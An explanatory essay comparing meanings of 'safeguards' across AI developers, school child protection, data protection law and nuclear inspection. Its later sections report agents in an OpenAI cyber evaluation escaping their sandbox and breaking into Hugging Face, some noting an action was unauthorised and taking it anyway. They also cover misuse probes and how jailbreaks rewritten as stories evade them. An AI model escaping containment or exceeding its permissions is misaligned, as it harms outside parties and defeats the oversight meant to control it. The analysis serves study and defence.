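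METR's counts show how many companies address a subject, but not how well. A policy with one vague sentence about refusing harmful requests and one with detailed tests would both count as having deployment mitigations. The comparison also dates from December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite and Google's latest version, so its quotations from those two companies cannot be relied on for their current terms.

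Writers on AI policy use "technical safeguards" even more broadly, to include watermarks, which are hidden signals that help people recognise AI-generated text or images. A watermark can help a newspaper identify a fake photograph, but it would not normally meet AISI's definition, because the user already has the harmful output by the time anybody checks for the mark.

### When two companies report strong safeguards

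These differences mean that two companies can both report strong safeguards after testing different things. Suppose one company finds that expert attackers need 200 hours to get its model to help with a biological weapon, and another finds that its monitor catches 98% of an agent's attempts to switch off its own activity log. Both results are about safeguards under OpenAI's definition. But the first company's agents might be able to switch off their logs unnoticed, and the second company's model might help with a weapon after an hour of clever prompting.

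Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met a goal for testing its safeguards against misuse. The goal was a method of finding jailbreaks that would at least match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic built an automated system and compared its findings with those from bounties that ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September.

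The comparison reflects well on Anthropic's ability to find weaknesses in those classifiers. It does not measure how strong the classifiers are, since a better red team finds more jailbreaks in the same classifiers. It also did not cover cyberattacks or Claude's behaviour as an agent, though someone who read only that Anthropic had achieved "world-class internal red-teaming" of its safeguards could easily assume that it did.

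Misuse tests can miss incidents that no malicious user asked for. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company with perfect misuse safeguards, in AISI's sense, could still have had such an incident.

Two companies that run the same tests can also differ on which safeguards are "sufficient", and a company's own standard can change because of what another company does. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It would first have to conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google likewise treats weak protections on other companies' models as a reason to think that its own release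 adds little risk.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. An attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains little from one more model, but a company that says "our safeguards are sufficient" could then mean either that the risk is low or that it is high and the new model barely adds to it. Anthropic promises to say so when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the company adds little to the overall risk. Readers of any company's report need that information to tell which meaning applies.

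### Why developers define the word broadly and evaluators narrowly

Developers have a practical reason to define safeguards broadly, since their protections depend on one another. Anthropic's 2024 plans had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks. Findings from the slower monitoring would help update the real-time classifiers. If the company could not fix a jailbreak immediately, it could adjust the model's prompt in the meantime. Testing only the real-time classifiers would miss much of the protection such a system provides.

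Similar reasoning applies to the theft of weights. Google points out that someone who has the weights may be able to remove any safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it, so a company with poor security could lose the benefit of even excellent filters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, extends the idea of layers across a model's whole life. It describes measures for research, internal use and public release, including sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach.

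OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes "technical safeguards" for training. At that stage a model may have no customers, so these safeguards cannot be misuse safeguards in AISI's sense. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It regards full safety cases as an aspiration, because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

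Evaluators need claims that a test could disprove. For example, a red team can check whether a person with a given level of skill can get a model to write a working attack within a week. The claim that a company's safeguards are "strong" is harder to test because no single result would contradict it. AISI expects clear problem statements to help the study of safeguards progress, as they have in other parts of machine learning. A narrow definition of safeguards makes such statements easier to write and results easier to compare between companies.

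A critic of OpenAI raised a version of this concern in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, arguing that the sections on safeguards generally "don't say anything about level of assurance", so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is largely fair. OpenAI promises to choose a measure of effectiveness and a threshold for each safeguard, but the framework does not give the thresholds and describes its lists of safeguards as illustrative, so an outsider could not use it to show that a particular safeguard had failed.

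OpenAI breaks its safeguards down into separate claims, for example that users cannot elicit a dangerous capability or that monitors will catch them in time, and suggests tests for each. These claims would be much easier to check if OpenAI published its thresholds, even with a definition this broad. AISI's definition does not include a threshold either, which is why the institute went on to produce its example safety case.

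That safety case also shows that evaluators need to go beyond narrow claims. A decision about releasing a model depends on the protections as a whole, so someone has to combine the results for the separate components. This is difficult because the components may share weaknesses, as layered filters can. A developer can reasonably call the whole system "safeguards" when it explains a decision, provided that it also says which part each test covered.

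The companies also differ from AISI over who should judge the result. AISI recommends involving third parties. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, but the company's leaders make the final decision and can do so without the group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only in limited circumstances, such as when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

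Developers usually judge for themselves whether their safeguards are sufficient, using tests they chose. Anthropic recognises this weakness. It writes that one company's view of good risk assessment and mitigation "may be very different from another's", and it would prefer third parties to decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate.

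## Safeguarding in child protection, data protection and other fields

Teachers, privacy lawyers and nuclear inspectors used "safeguard" and "safeguarding" long before AI developers did. In their fields, the words usually refer to a duty to someone or a check on what others have done. An organisation can often meet such a requirement without changing an AI model.

The law firm Browne Jacobson's *KCSiE 2026* calls schools' systems for filtering and monitoring internet traffic "safeguards" and a key part of a school's "safeguarding duties". "Safeguards" here refers to software, and "safeguarding duties" to the school's responsibility for its pupils. A school could install the software and still fail in its duty if nobody read the alerts.

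### The duty in English schools

*Keeping children safe in education 2026*, the Department for Education's current statutory guidance for schools and colleges in England, defines safeguarding and promoting children's welfare as helping children as soon as problems emerge; protecting them from maltreatment at home, elsewhere or online; preventing damage to their health or development; ensuring that they grow up with safe and effective care; and acting to give all of them "the best outcomes". It defines a child as anyone under 18. Much of this definition of safeguarding goes beyond what AI developers mean by preventing harm, because it requires adults to help a child even when nobody has done anything wrong.

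Child protection is narrower than safeguarding. Safeguarding Warwickshire's *Model Child Protection and Safeguarding Policy 2026-2027* (2026), a template that schools can adapt, defines it as protecting individual children who are suffering, or are likely to suffer, significant harm. Under this definition, reporting a child's unexplained injuries to social services is both safeguarding and child protection, while a lesson about online scams is only safeguarding.

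The duty comes from several laws. Enfield Council's *Model Child Protection and Safeguarding Policy (2026)* cites section 175 of the Education Act 2002, which requires schools and local authorities to safeguard pupils and promote their welfare. Schools must "have regard to" the national guidance when carrying out this duty. In the guidance, "must" marks a legal requirement, and "should" marks advice that schools ought to follow unless they have a good reason not to.

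Every school should have a designated safeguarding lead, who advises other staff and works with outside services such as children's social care. The Department for Education explains that no single practitioner can have a full picture of a child's circumstances. A teacher may notice that a pupil is tired, and the attendance officer may notice that the same pupil is often absent, but neither fact means much until someone puts them together. Staff should therefore pass on their concerns, though only to people who need to know. They should never promise a child that they will keep a report of abuse secret.

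An inspector would judge this work mainly by whether staff noticed a problem, recorded it and acted. Under the Warwickshire template, the safeguarding lead records the reasons for each decision about whether to refer a child to another agency.

Adults have a separate safeguarding system. In England, the Care Act 2014 requires a council to make enquiries if it reasonably suspects that an adult with care needs is at risk of abuse or neglect and cannot protect themselves because of those needs. The adult's own wishes usually carry more weight than a child's would.

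According to HCR Law's *KCSIE 2026 key safeguarding updates*, the 2026 guidance is the first edition to refer explicitly to AI as a safeguarding risk. For example, its section on nude images of under-18s covers AI-generated images. The procedure for dealing with a concern stays the same. In a training text, *Module 3 Developing the safe use of AI in education Transcript*, the Department for Education tells staff to follow the statutory guidance for any safeguarding concern, "whether or not it's related to AI".

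### What the government expects of AI products

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product standards updated in January 2026, turns parts of this duty into software requirements. It is mainly for companies that develop AI products or supply them to schools and colleges.

Products for pupils should reliably prevent them from generating or reaching harmful content. The filter has to work throughout a conversation, in several languages, on images and despite common misspellings, and it should take account of a pupil's age and needs. Stone King's *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards* notes that suppliers must now build filtering into the product instead of relying on add-ons. The filter can still be separate from the model, because the Department for Education's standards on design and testing can apply to "a separate safety layer". A supplier could therefore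 presumably put a classifier around a model it rents from another company.

A filter can also block too much. *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026) quotes an earlier edition of the statutory guidance, which warned schools that "over blocking" could lead to unreasonable restrictions. For instance, a filter that blocked every mention of suicide would hinder a class studying *Romeo and Juliet*.

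Products should also log what pupils write and what the system replies. If a pupil tries to reach harmful content, the product should alert a local supervisor, explain to the pupil why it blocked the content, and suggest where to find support. A separate requirement covers messages that reveal a possible safeguarding issue, even if the pupil has not asked for anything harmful. Before the product goes live, the school has to enter the contact details of its safeguarding lead, who receives high-risk alerts.

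The January update added standards on mental health. A product should look for signs of distress such as mentions of self-harm, a sudden increase in requests for help, more use at night, or phrases like "no one will help". Depending on the signs, it might direct the pupil to a support page or alert the safeguarding lead.

Most of this falls outside the AI Security Institute's definition of a misuse safeguard, because a pupil who writes at 2 a.m. that nobody cares is not trying to get harmful help. Other standards concern the product's own effect on pupils. It should not flatter them, give them full solutions before they have made a real attempt, or try to keep them talking. Resistance to jailbreaks does not ensure that an AI tutor meets any of these standards.

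The standards have less legal force than the duty behind them. The online safety charity SWGfL describes the 2025 version as non-statutory. Eduverse's *England — Keeping children safe in education 2026 (online safety chapter)*, a summary for education technology suppliers, explains that the statutory guidance refers to the product standards but that nobody can enforce the guidance directly against a supplier. The guidance affects suppliers through their contracts with schools, much as Australia's voluntary guardrails can become binding once a supplier agrees to them.

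Stronger rules may follow. Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026) reported on 3 November that the government was working on a code of practice for education technology. A week later, the government published proposals that cover AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). On 17 November, Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) attributed this view to Paul Waugh, an education minister. That view is hard to reconcile with the January standards, which list chatbots and personal tutors among the products they cover.

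### Safeguards in data protection law

The product standards also use "safeguards" to mean protections for users' data, as distinct from protections against harmful content. A product's privacy notice should state whether "appropriate safeguards" are in place if users' data leaves the UK or the EU. These are typically contract terms that require the recipient to protect the data.

In data protection law, a safeguard protects the person whose data an organisation uses. For automated decisions, the main example is Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic loan refusal would normally qualify, but a film recommendation would not.

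The article allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must take suitable measures to safeguard the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. These must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself set out suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health.

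If a lender's software refuses an applicant because it has confused them with someone else, the applicant must be able to reach a person at the lender, explain the mistake and have the decision reconsidered. European data protection authorities state in guidance that human involvement has to be meaningful, so an employee approving every output without considering it does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

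It can be hard to tell when a decision is "solely" automated. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores used by banks. The court found that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. Article 22 of the GDPR can therefore apply even when a human is involved at the end of the process.

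Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 with provisions that permit more kinds of automated decision but mostly keep the tighter limits for sensitive data. They still require safeguards for significant decisions, including information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result.

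A lender could provide all of these safeguards by training reviewers and setting up an appeals process, even if its model kept making the same mistakes. Retraining the model to make fewer mistakes would help future applicants but would not give anyone the right to contest a decision.

The EU AI Act sometimes uses "safeguards" similarly. As adopted in 2024, its Article 10 lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as data about ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards for people's rights and freedoms. The conditions include strict control of access, a ban on passing the data to others, and deletion once the provider has corrected the bias. These safeguards concern what happens to the data, although correcting the bias may well change the model.

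### Mathematical guarantees and nuclear inspections

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, uses the word for something much more technical. Its Safeguarded AI programme, launched in 2024, aimed to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees. Researchers would write a mathematical model of the setting in which an AI would operate, such as an electricity grid, and a precise specification of what must not happen there. The AI would propose a way to run the grid, along with a proof that the proposal met the specification or had only a very small chance of breaching it. A separate program would check the proof before anyone used the proposal.

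Unlike testing a filter against known attacks, a proof can cover every situation the mathematical model describes. But if the model left out a way for a power line to fail, a valid proof would offer no protection against that failure. A specification for "keep this pupil safe" would also be much harder to write than one for a grid's permitted voltage. This describes the programme's original plan, and its direction may have changed since launch.

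Nuclear safeguards are checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States keep accounts of their material, and inspectors compare these accounts with their own measurements. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits. Safeguards aim to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of material, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium, in time for other countries to respond. They also aim to deter diversion by making detection likely.

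These safeguards do not physically stop a government from taking the material. Making reactors less likely to melt down is a separate field, nuclear safety. An AI company would probably use "safeguards" for the equivalent of both.

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Other proposals for international agreements would have inspectors track advanced AI chips and check that they are not used for forbidden training runs. The comparison with nuclear material works best for chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. It works less well for finished models, because model weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied. Chips also have many legitimate uses, so inspectors who find one in a data centre learn little about what it is computing.

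### A message to a school chatbot

Suppose a 14-year-old in England is using a school's homework chatbot at home at 11 p.m. on a Sunday. In the middle of a history essay, the pupil writes that their stepfather hit them again, that they are scared of tomorrow night, and that the chatbot must not tell anyone. The school should not assume that the message is a joke or part of a story, though it might be.

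A misuse safeguard does not apply here, because the pupil has not asked for dangerous information. A filter for violent content might still flag the message by mistake and replace the reply with a notice that the topic is not allowed. This would count as one more false alarm for the filter, but it could discourage the pupil from telling anyone else.

The school's safeguarding duty requires more. The statutory guidance addresses staff, so the chatbot itself owes the pupil no duty, but the school can act only if it learns of the message. Under the product standards, the chatbot should alert the safeguarding lead, direct the pupil to human help and avoid any suggestion of secrecy, such as agreeing to keep the message private. The safeguarding lead would then read the message, consider what else the school knows about the pupil, and decide whether to contact children's social care or the police.

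Data protection law does not generally prevent this, but it restricts who sees the message and what else happens to it. The Data Protection Act 2018 permits organisations to use sensitive data without consent if doing so is necessary to protect a child from harm and certain other conditions apply, for example that asking for consent would undermine the protection. The rules on automated decisions probably would not apply to an alert that a person assesses before deciding what to do. They could apply if the software gave the pupil a risk score and the school referred every pupil above a certain score without further review.

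| | Misuse safeguard | School's safeguarding duty | Data protection safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | What a user could do with the model's help | The pupil's safety and welfare | The rights of people whose data the system uses, including the stepfather |
| Does the message call for action? | No | Yes | Yes, in how the school and supplier handle it |
| What should happen? | The conversation continues | Someone assesses the risk and gets help | Only people who need the message see it, and a person reviews any significant automated decision |
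| Should an adult be told? | Not addressed | Yes, the safeguarding lead | Permitted if necessary and proportionate |

The first conflict is over the pupil's request for secrecy. A general-purpose assistant might treat a private conversation as confidential unless somebody asked for help with a crime. The school cannot offer that confidentiality, and the product standards refer to guidance that children should know when someone is monitoring them. A clear notice may discourage some pupils from writing about abuse. Hiding the monitoring might lead to more reports at first, but it would be unfair to pupils, and they would be less likely to trust the school once they found out.

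It also matters which adult is told. An automatic email to the pupil's parents could reach the stepfather. The Warwickshire template encourages staff to involve parents unless doing so could put the child at greater risk, which a chatbot is poorly placed to judge. Class teachers may not need the details. The product standards call for reports that show teachers how much personal information pupils share without revealing what they wrote. But the safeguarding lead would usually need to see the message itself.

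Many staff are unsure what information they may share. The Department for Education's consultation on new guidance, *Statutory guidance for information sharing duty*, acknowledges "longstanding confusion and inconsistency" and aims to clarify how sharing relates to consent, confidentiality and data protection.

Another conflict is over how the message is kept and used afterwards. A developer that wants to improve its misuse filters has a reason to keep unusual conversations and study them. Under the product standards, suppliers should store only the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, and should use it for nothing else. But the school has to keep a detailed record, and under the Warwickshire template, child protection files follow pupils when they change schools. The pupil's words might therefore stay in a school file for years, while the supplier should delete its copy much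 sooner.

Closing accounts can also work against safeguarding. If a different pupil repeatedly asked for ways to hurt themselves, a developer might block the requests and eventually ban the account. This would stop the pupil from getting harmful information from that model, so the misuse safeguard would have worked. But if nobody told the school, the pupil would still be in danger, and the school would have missed a chance to learn about it.

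Alerting an adult to every possible danger could produce so many false alarms that the adult misses real ones. Suppose 1,000 pupils each send 20 messages a week, and four of the 20,000 messages reveal a real danger. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 200 false alarms a week, or 40 each school day. The safeguarding lead might start skimming the alerts and overlook one of the four. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce the workload, but the detector might then miss a child who described abuse indirectly. Misuse filters involve a similar trade-off, but their false alarms mostly inconvenience users. In safeguarding, a false alarm could lead an adult to question a child about their family.

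Even a correct alert may not reach anyone in time. The Warwickshire template provides for a safeguarding lead or deputy to be available during working hours in term time, and for cover during school activities at other times. Homework done at home on a Sunday night may not count as a school activity. The product standards require high-risk alerts "within an agreed timescale", so the school and the supplier must agree how quickly the software sends them. They also need to decide who will read an alert sent at 11 p.m., and what the chatbot should tell a frightened pupil if nobody is available until morning.

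## Methods and events described by more than one term

One message to a school chatbot can call for several kinds of protection, and people often use several names for the same protection or failure.

### A probe that filters traffic

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a web page about the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, uses most of these terms. It describes jailbreaks as ways around "safety guardrails" and calls the classifiers that block them "safeguards". It says the probe "builds on our interpretability research", and Anthropic filed the page under "Alignment". Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* calls its probes a "misuse mitigation" but lists "Interpretability" among its keywords. Nanda co-wrote the paper, although a probe that only filters traffic would not count as interpretability under the grid Nanda's team published.

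Designers of such a probe must choose how to combine information from many tokens into one verdict. DeepMind tried a standard design that takes a weighted average over the whole prompt. It missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks but 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts, where the harmful words were a tiny part of the text. The design DeepMind selected takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks, even though DeepMind had trained it only on short prompts.

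Anthropic's probe keeps a running average so that one odd token does not trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also assesses the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a newer probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe contains a small recurrent network that updates a memory after each token. The researchers labelled each request, action and explanation in a conversation separately, which trains the probe to flag a harmful request and clear the flag if the model refuses.

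| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Beam |
| Harm | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
| What the probe covers | The user's input | The whole exchange | Requests, reasoning, replies and actions |
| Cost | Over 10,000 times less than a language model used as a classifier | Whole system: 3.5% of the previous generation's computation | Output slows by 0.6% with an extra graphics processor, or 4.8% without one |
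| Harmless material flagged | 0.7% of short ordinary prompts; 6.7% of short harmless security questions | Whole system: 0.05% of all traffic | 5.4% of difficult agent sessions; 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions |
| Attacks missed | 8.6% of short, plain attacks; 42% of attacks rewritten as stories | Whole system: one serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts | 6.9% of harmful passages |

These figures do not show which probe is best, because each company used its own tests and Anthropic's results include the second classifier. About 5.5% of real traffic reached that classifier during a month-long trial.

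Overall scores can also hide weaknesses. DeepMind's selected probe had an overall error of 2.6% but missed 42% of the attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. DeepMind weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack because, as in the filter example, harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21% of the rewritten attacks. Using it only for the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe was uncertain gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

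Reflection AI's probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had trained it for this one task on over a million labelled passages. On a separate set of isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed. In a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, the probe cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had never faced the probe and so could not have adapted to it.

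### Whether the probe explains anything

A successful misuse probe, like the probes in earlier interpretability research, shows that a model's activations carry certain information, in this case about harm. Anthropic found that its probe performed worse when it used activations from fewer layers, which suggests that no single layer holds all the useful information.

Anthropic writes that Claude's activations reflect something like "this seems harmful" when it processes a dubious request, and compares the probe's signal to Claude's "gut intuitions". The probe's error rates do not establish that this comparison is accurate, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Intervening on the activations could show whether this information affects Claude's answers.

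Anthropic has some evidence that its probe picks up something that text classifiers miss. Two text classifiers' scores agreed more with each other than the probe's scores agreed with a text classifier's, and combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. These results are a good reason to use a probe and a text classifier together, but they don't show what the probe detects.

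*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a monitor gains from the computation that produced a model's answer. In one task, a model judged who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, with and without a hint from the user. The monitor had to tell from the run with the hint whether the hint had changed the answer. Some monitors used the activations from that run. Others used activations from the same model as it reread the conversation in a different format or with an added system prompt, so they had the same words but not the original computation.

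Monitors with the original activations scored 0.96 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. Most of the information the monitors needed was therefore available when the model reread the text. The original activations helped more when rewording the question changed the model's behaviour. These monitors were more elaborate than a typical probe and were not used to detect misuse. But a misuse probe probably needs the original computation even less, since the harmful request is usually in the text.

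DeepMind's search for better probe designs also shows that a useful probe requires little explanation. DeepMind had an AI system, AlphaEvolve, write and test about 2,500 designs. It kept two, one of which performed about as well as the selected probe. Late in the search, the best programs contained comments about ideas that the researchers found hard to understand, such as "Holographic Attention".

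A production probe is thus mainly a useful signal, and it supports only a modest claim about what the model's activations contain. Unlike a text filter, it depends on one model's activations, so it needs different upkeep. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) concerns what goes wrong when a developer updates the model but leaves the probe unchanged. A company that thinks of its probe as an ordinary guardrail might overlook this problem, since a text filter can stay in place when the model changes.

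### Three names for refusal training

Developers use different terms for refusal training. NVIDIA's paper on NeMo Guardrails counts the effects of such training as "embedded" rails. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists the training among its safeguards against malicious users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes it as "aligning the model's behavior directly during training".

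"Guardrail" suggests a component that an application's operator can adjust and a tester can switch off. A bank that rents a model can rewrite a rule in NeMo Guardrails in an afternoon, but if the model itself refuses too much or too little, the bank usually has to wait for the developer to retrain it. Testers also can't switch off refusal training, so to measure its effect they need a version of the model without it, which usually only the developer has.

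The term "safeguard" implies that the developer is responsible for preventing misuse, and the natural way to test a safeguard is to attack it. Anthropic did this when it tried its artificial jailbreaks on Claude without the classifiers, which left only Claude's training to prevent misuse. Anthropic calls this version of Claude "unguarded", even though the same page mentions Claude's "built-in safety training". Training therefore doesn't seem to count as a guard in that passage, but it probably does where the page describes jailbreaks as circumventing "safety guardrails".

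When refusal is discussed as "alignment", it is one part of the larger aim of making the model behave as its developers intend. The people who train the model are responsible for alignment, and their tests have to include harmless requests. A model that refused every question about computer security would do very well against jailbreaks but would be badly aligned, because its developers want it to help people defend their systems.

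OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra uses one word, "protections", for measures against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". These dangers differ, because a model could refuse every harmful request and still do something harmful on its own initiative during a long task. Using one word is reasonable for a filter that blocks an action whether the user or the model initiated it. But red-teamers who pose as malicious users would test the protections only against misuse.

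### What people said had failed at Hugging Face

Both dangers were at issue when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the July 2026 evaluation. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had "reduced cyber refusals" and had run without the classifiers it uses in production. It added that it had "intentionally not enabled" its deployment safeguards, because the evaluation was meant to test the models' cyber abilities.

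Journalists used shorter descriptions. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' "safeguards". SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) described OpenAI as loosening a "safety guardrail". Either word could refer to the refusals, the classifiers or both. SecureWorld probably did not mean the sandbox around the agents, because it reported that the same kind of guardrail later obstructed Hugging Face's clean-up. Refusals and filters can block a defender's requests because they resemble an attacker's, but a sandbox at OpenAI could not have obstructed Hugging Face.

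Other reports focused on the sandbox. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) uses the term "containment" in its headline. A photo caption in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the agents as escaping OpenAI's "control", which could mean the sandbox or the company's authority over its models.

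OpenAI broadened its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), where it wrote that the models had circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had taken "misaligned" actions. It also acknowledged that it had not extended the safeguards on its public models to all internal evaluations and had responded poorly to early warnings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* divides the company's plans into security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response.

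*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, avoids blaming any one protection in its title. It calls the event a "hack" and sets out to understand what the agents did and why. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants inquiries into such incidents to establish which safeguards were active and, separately, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

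State officials focused on OpenAI's precautions. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports 15 states' view that the model operated "without adequate safeguards or oversight". California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper's headline refers to OpenAI building AI "without safeguards". That is a stronger charge, and it would be hard to sustain if a sandbox counts as a safeguard.

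These descriptions can all be true, but each needs different evidence. Containment clearly failed, because the agents got out of a sandbox that was in use. The production classifiers were switched off, so they could not fail, although switching them off may have been a mistake. OpenAI later tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation, to support the claim that missing safeguards mattered. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both findings come from the company under scrutiny, which already knew what to look for by then.

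The evidence of misalignment comes mainly from the agents' written reasoning. Some agents wrote that an action was probably unauthorised but took it anyway, while others refused to take part. The public broadcaster KQED made the same complaint without using the technical term, writing that the models "were not told to leave the building".

The test with ChatGPT's system prompt makes it harder to separate misalignment from missing safeguards. Under some definitions a system prompt is a guardrail, and adding one, along with other software, made the model behave much more as OpenAI intended. The agents' behaviour in July therefore depended on both their training and what OpenAI had left out of the evaluation.

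### Five questions to ask

In each of these cases, a reader can usually work out what a speaker means by asking what the measure acts on, who applies it, at what stage, against which harm, and what evidence would show that it had failed. For a misuse probe, the answers depend on which term the speaker has in mind.

| Question | Interpretability | Runtime guardrail | Misuse safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
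| What does it act on? | Nothing, unless researchers alter the activations to test an explanation | A request, reply or action | A user's ability to get harmful help |
| Who applies it? | Researchers with access to the model's internals | Whoever runs the service | The model's developer |
| At what stage? | Any | While the model is in use | From planning to retesting after release |
| Against which harm? | Possibly none | Whatever the operator's policy forbids | A stated kind of misuse by stated attackers |
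| What would show failure? | An intervention that contradicts the explanation | Missed violations or too many false alarms | Attackers getting the help despite the whole system |

The questions also help clarify looser uses of these words. The survey by Barez and colleagues has a section called "Proposed Guardrails for Automated Interpretability". These guardrails apply to how people automate research, and are not software that filters a model's replies.

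OpenAI's August statement is a harder example. It describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards", which could mean that OpenAI had weakened the models' training, switched off its filters or relaxed the sandbox.

The two statements together show that the safeguards would have included the models' tendency to refuse, the classifiers, the production system prompts and the monitoring of written reasoning. They do not seem to include the sandbox, which OpenAI says it had tested and which the agents got round by exploiting unknown flaws. OpenAI reduced the safeguards itself during internal testing, so the phrase does not describe something an attacker or the agents did, or refer to the protections on ChatGPT. The Pennsylvania press release could mislead a reader because it says that OpenAI "released" the model, which OpenAI describes as an internal research model never intended for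 the public.

It is less clear how to classify the harm. OpenAI says the missing classifiers prevent high-risk cyber activity, which would include both activity a malicious user requests and activity an agent starts on its own. The incident involved no malicious user, so it does not test safeguards against misuse. It also cannot show that a safeguard failed if that safeguard was off. The relevant evidence is the result when OpenAI repeats the evaluation with the safeguards on.

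A clearer sentence would be: "We tested models that refused fewer cyber requests, without the classifiers, system prompts and monitoring we use elsewhere." An outsider who wanted to repeat the test would still need to know whether OpenAI had trained the models differently or only given them different instructions, because "reduced cyber refusals" could mean either.
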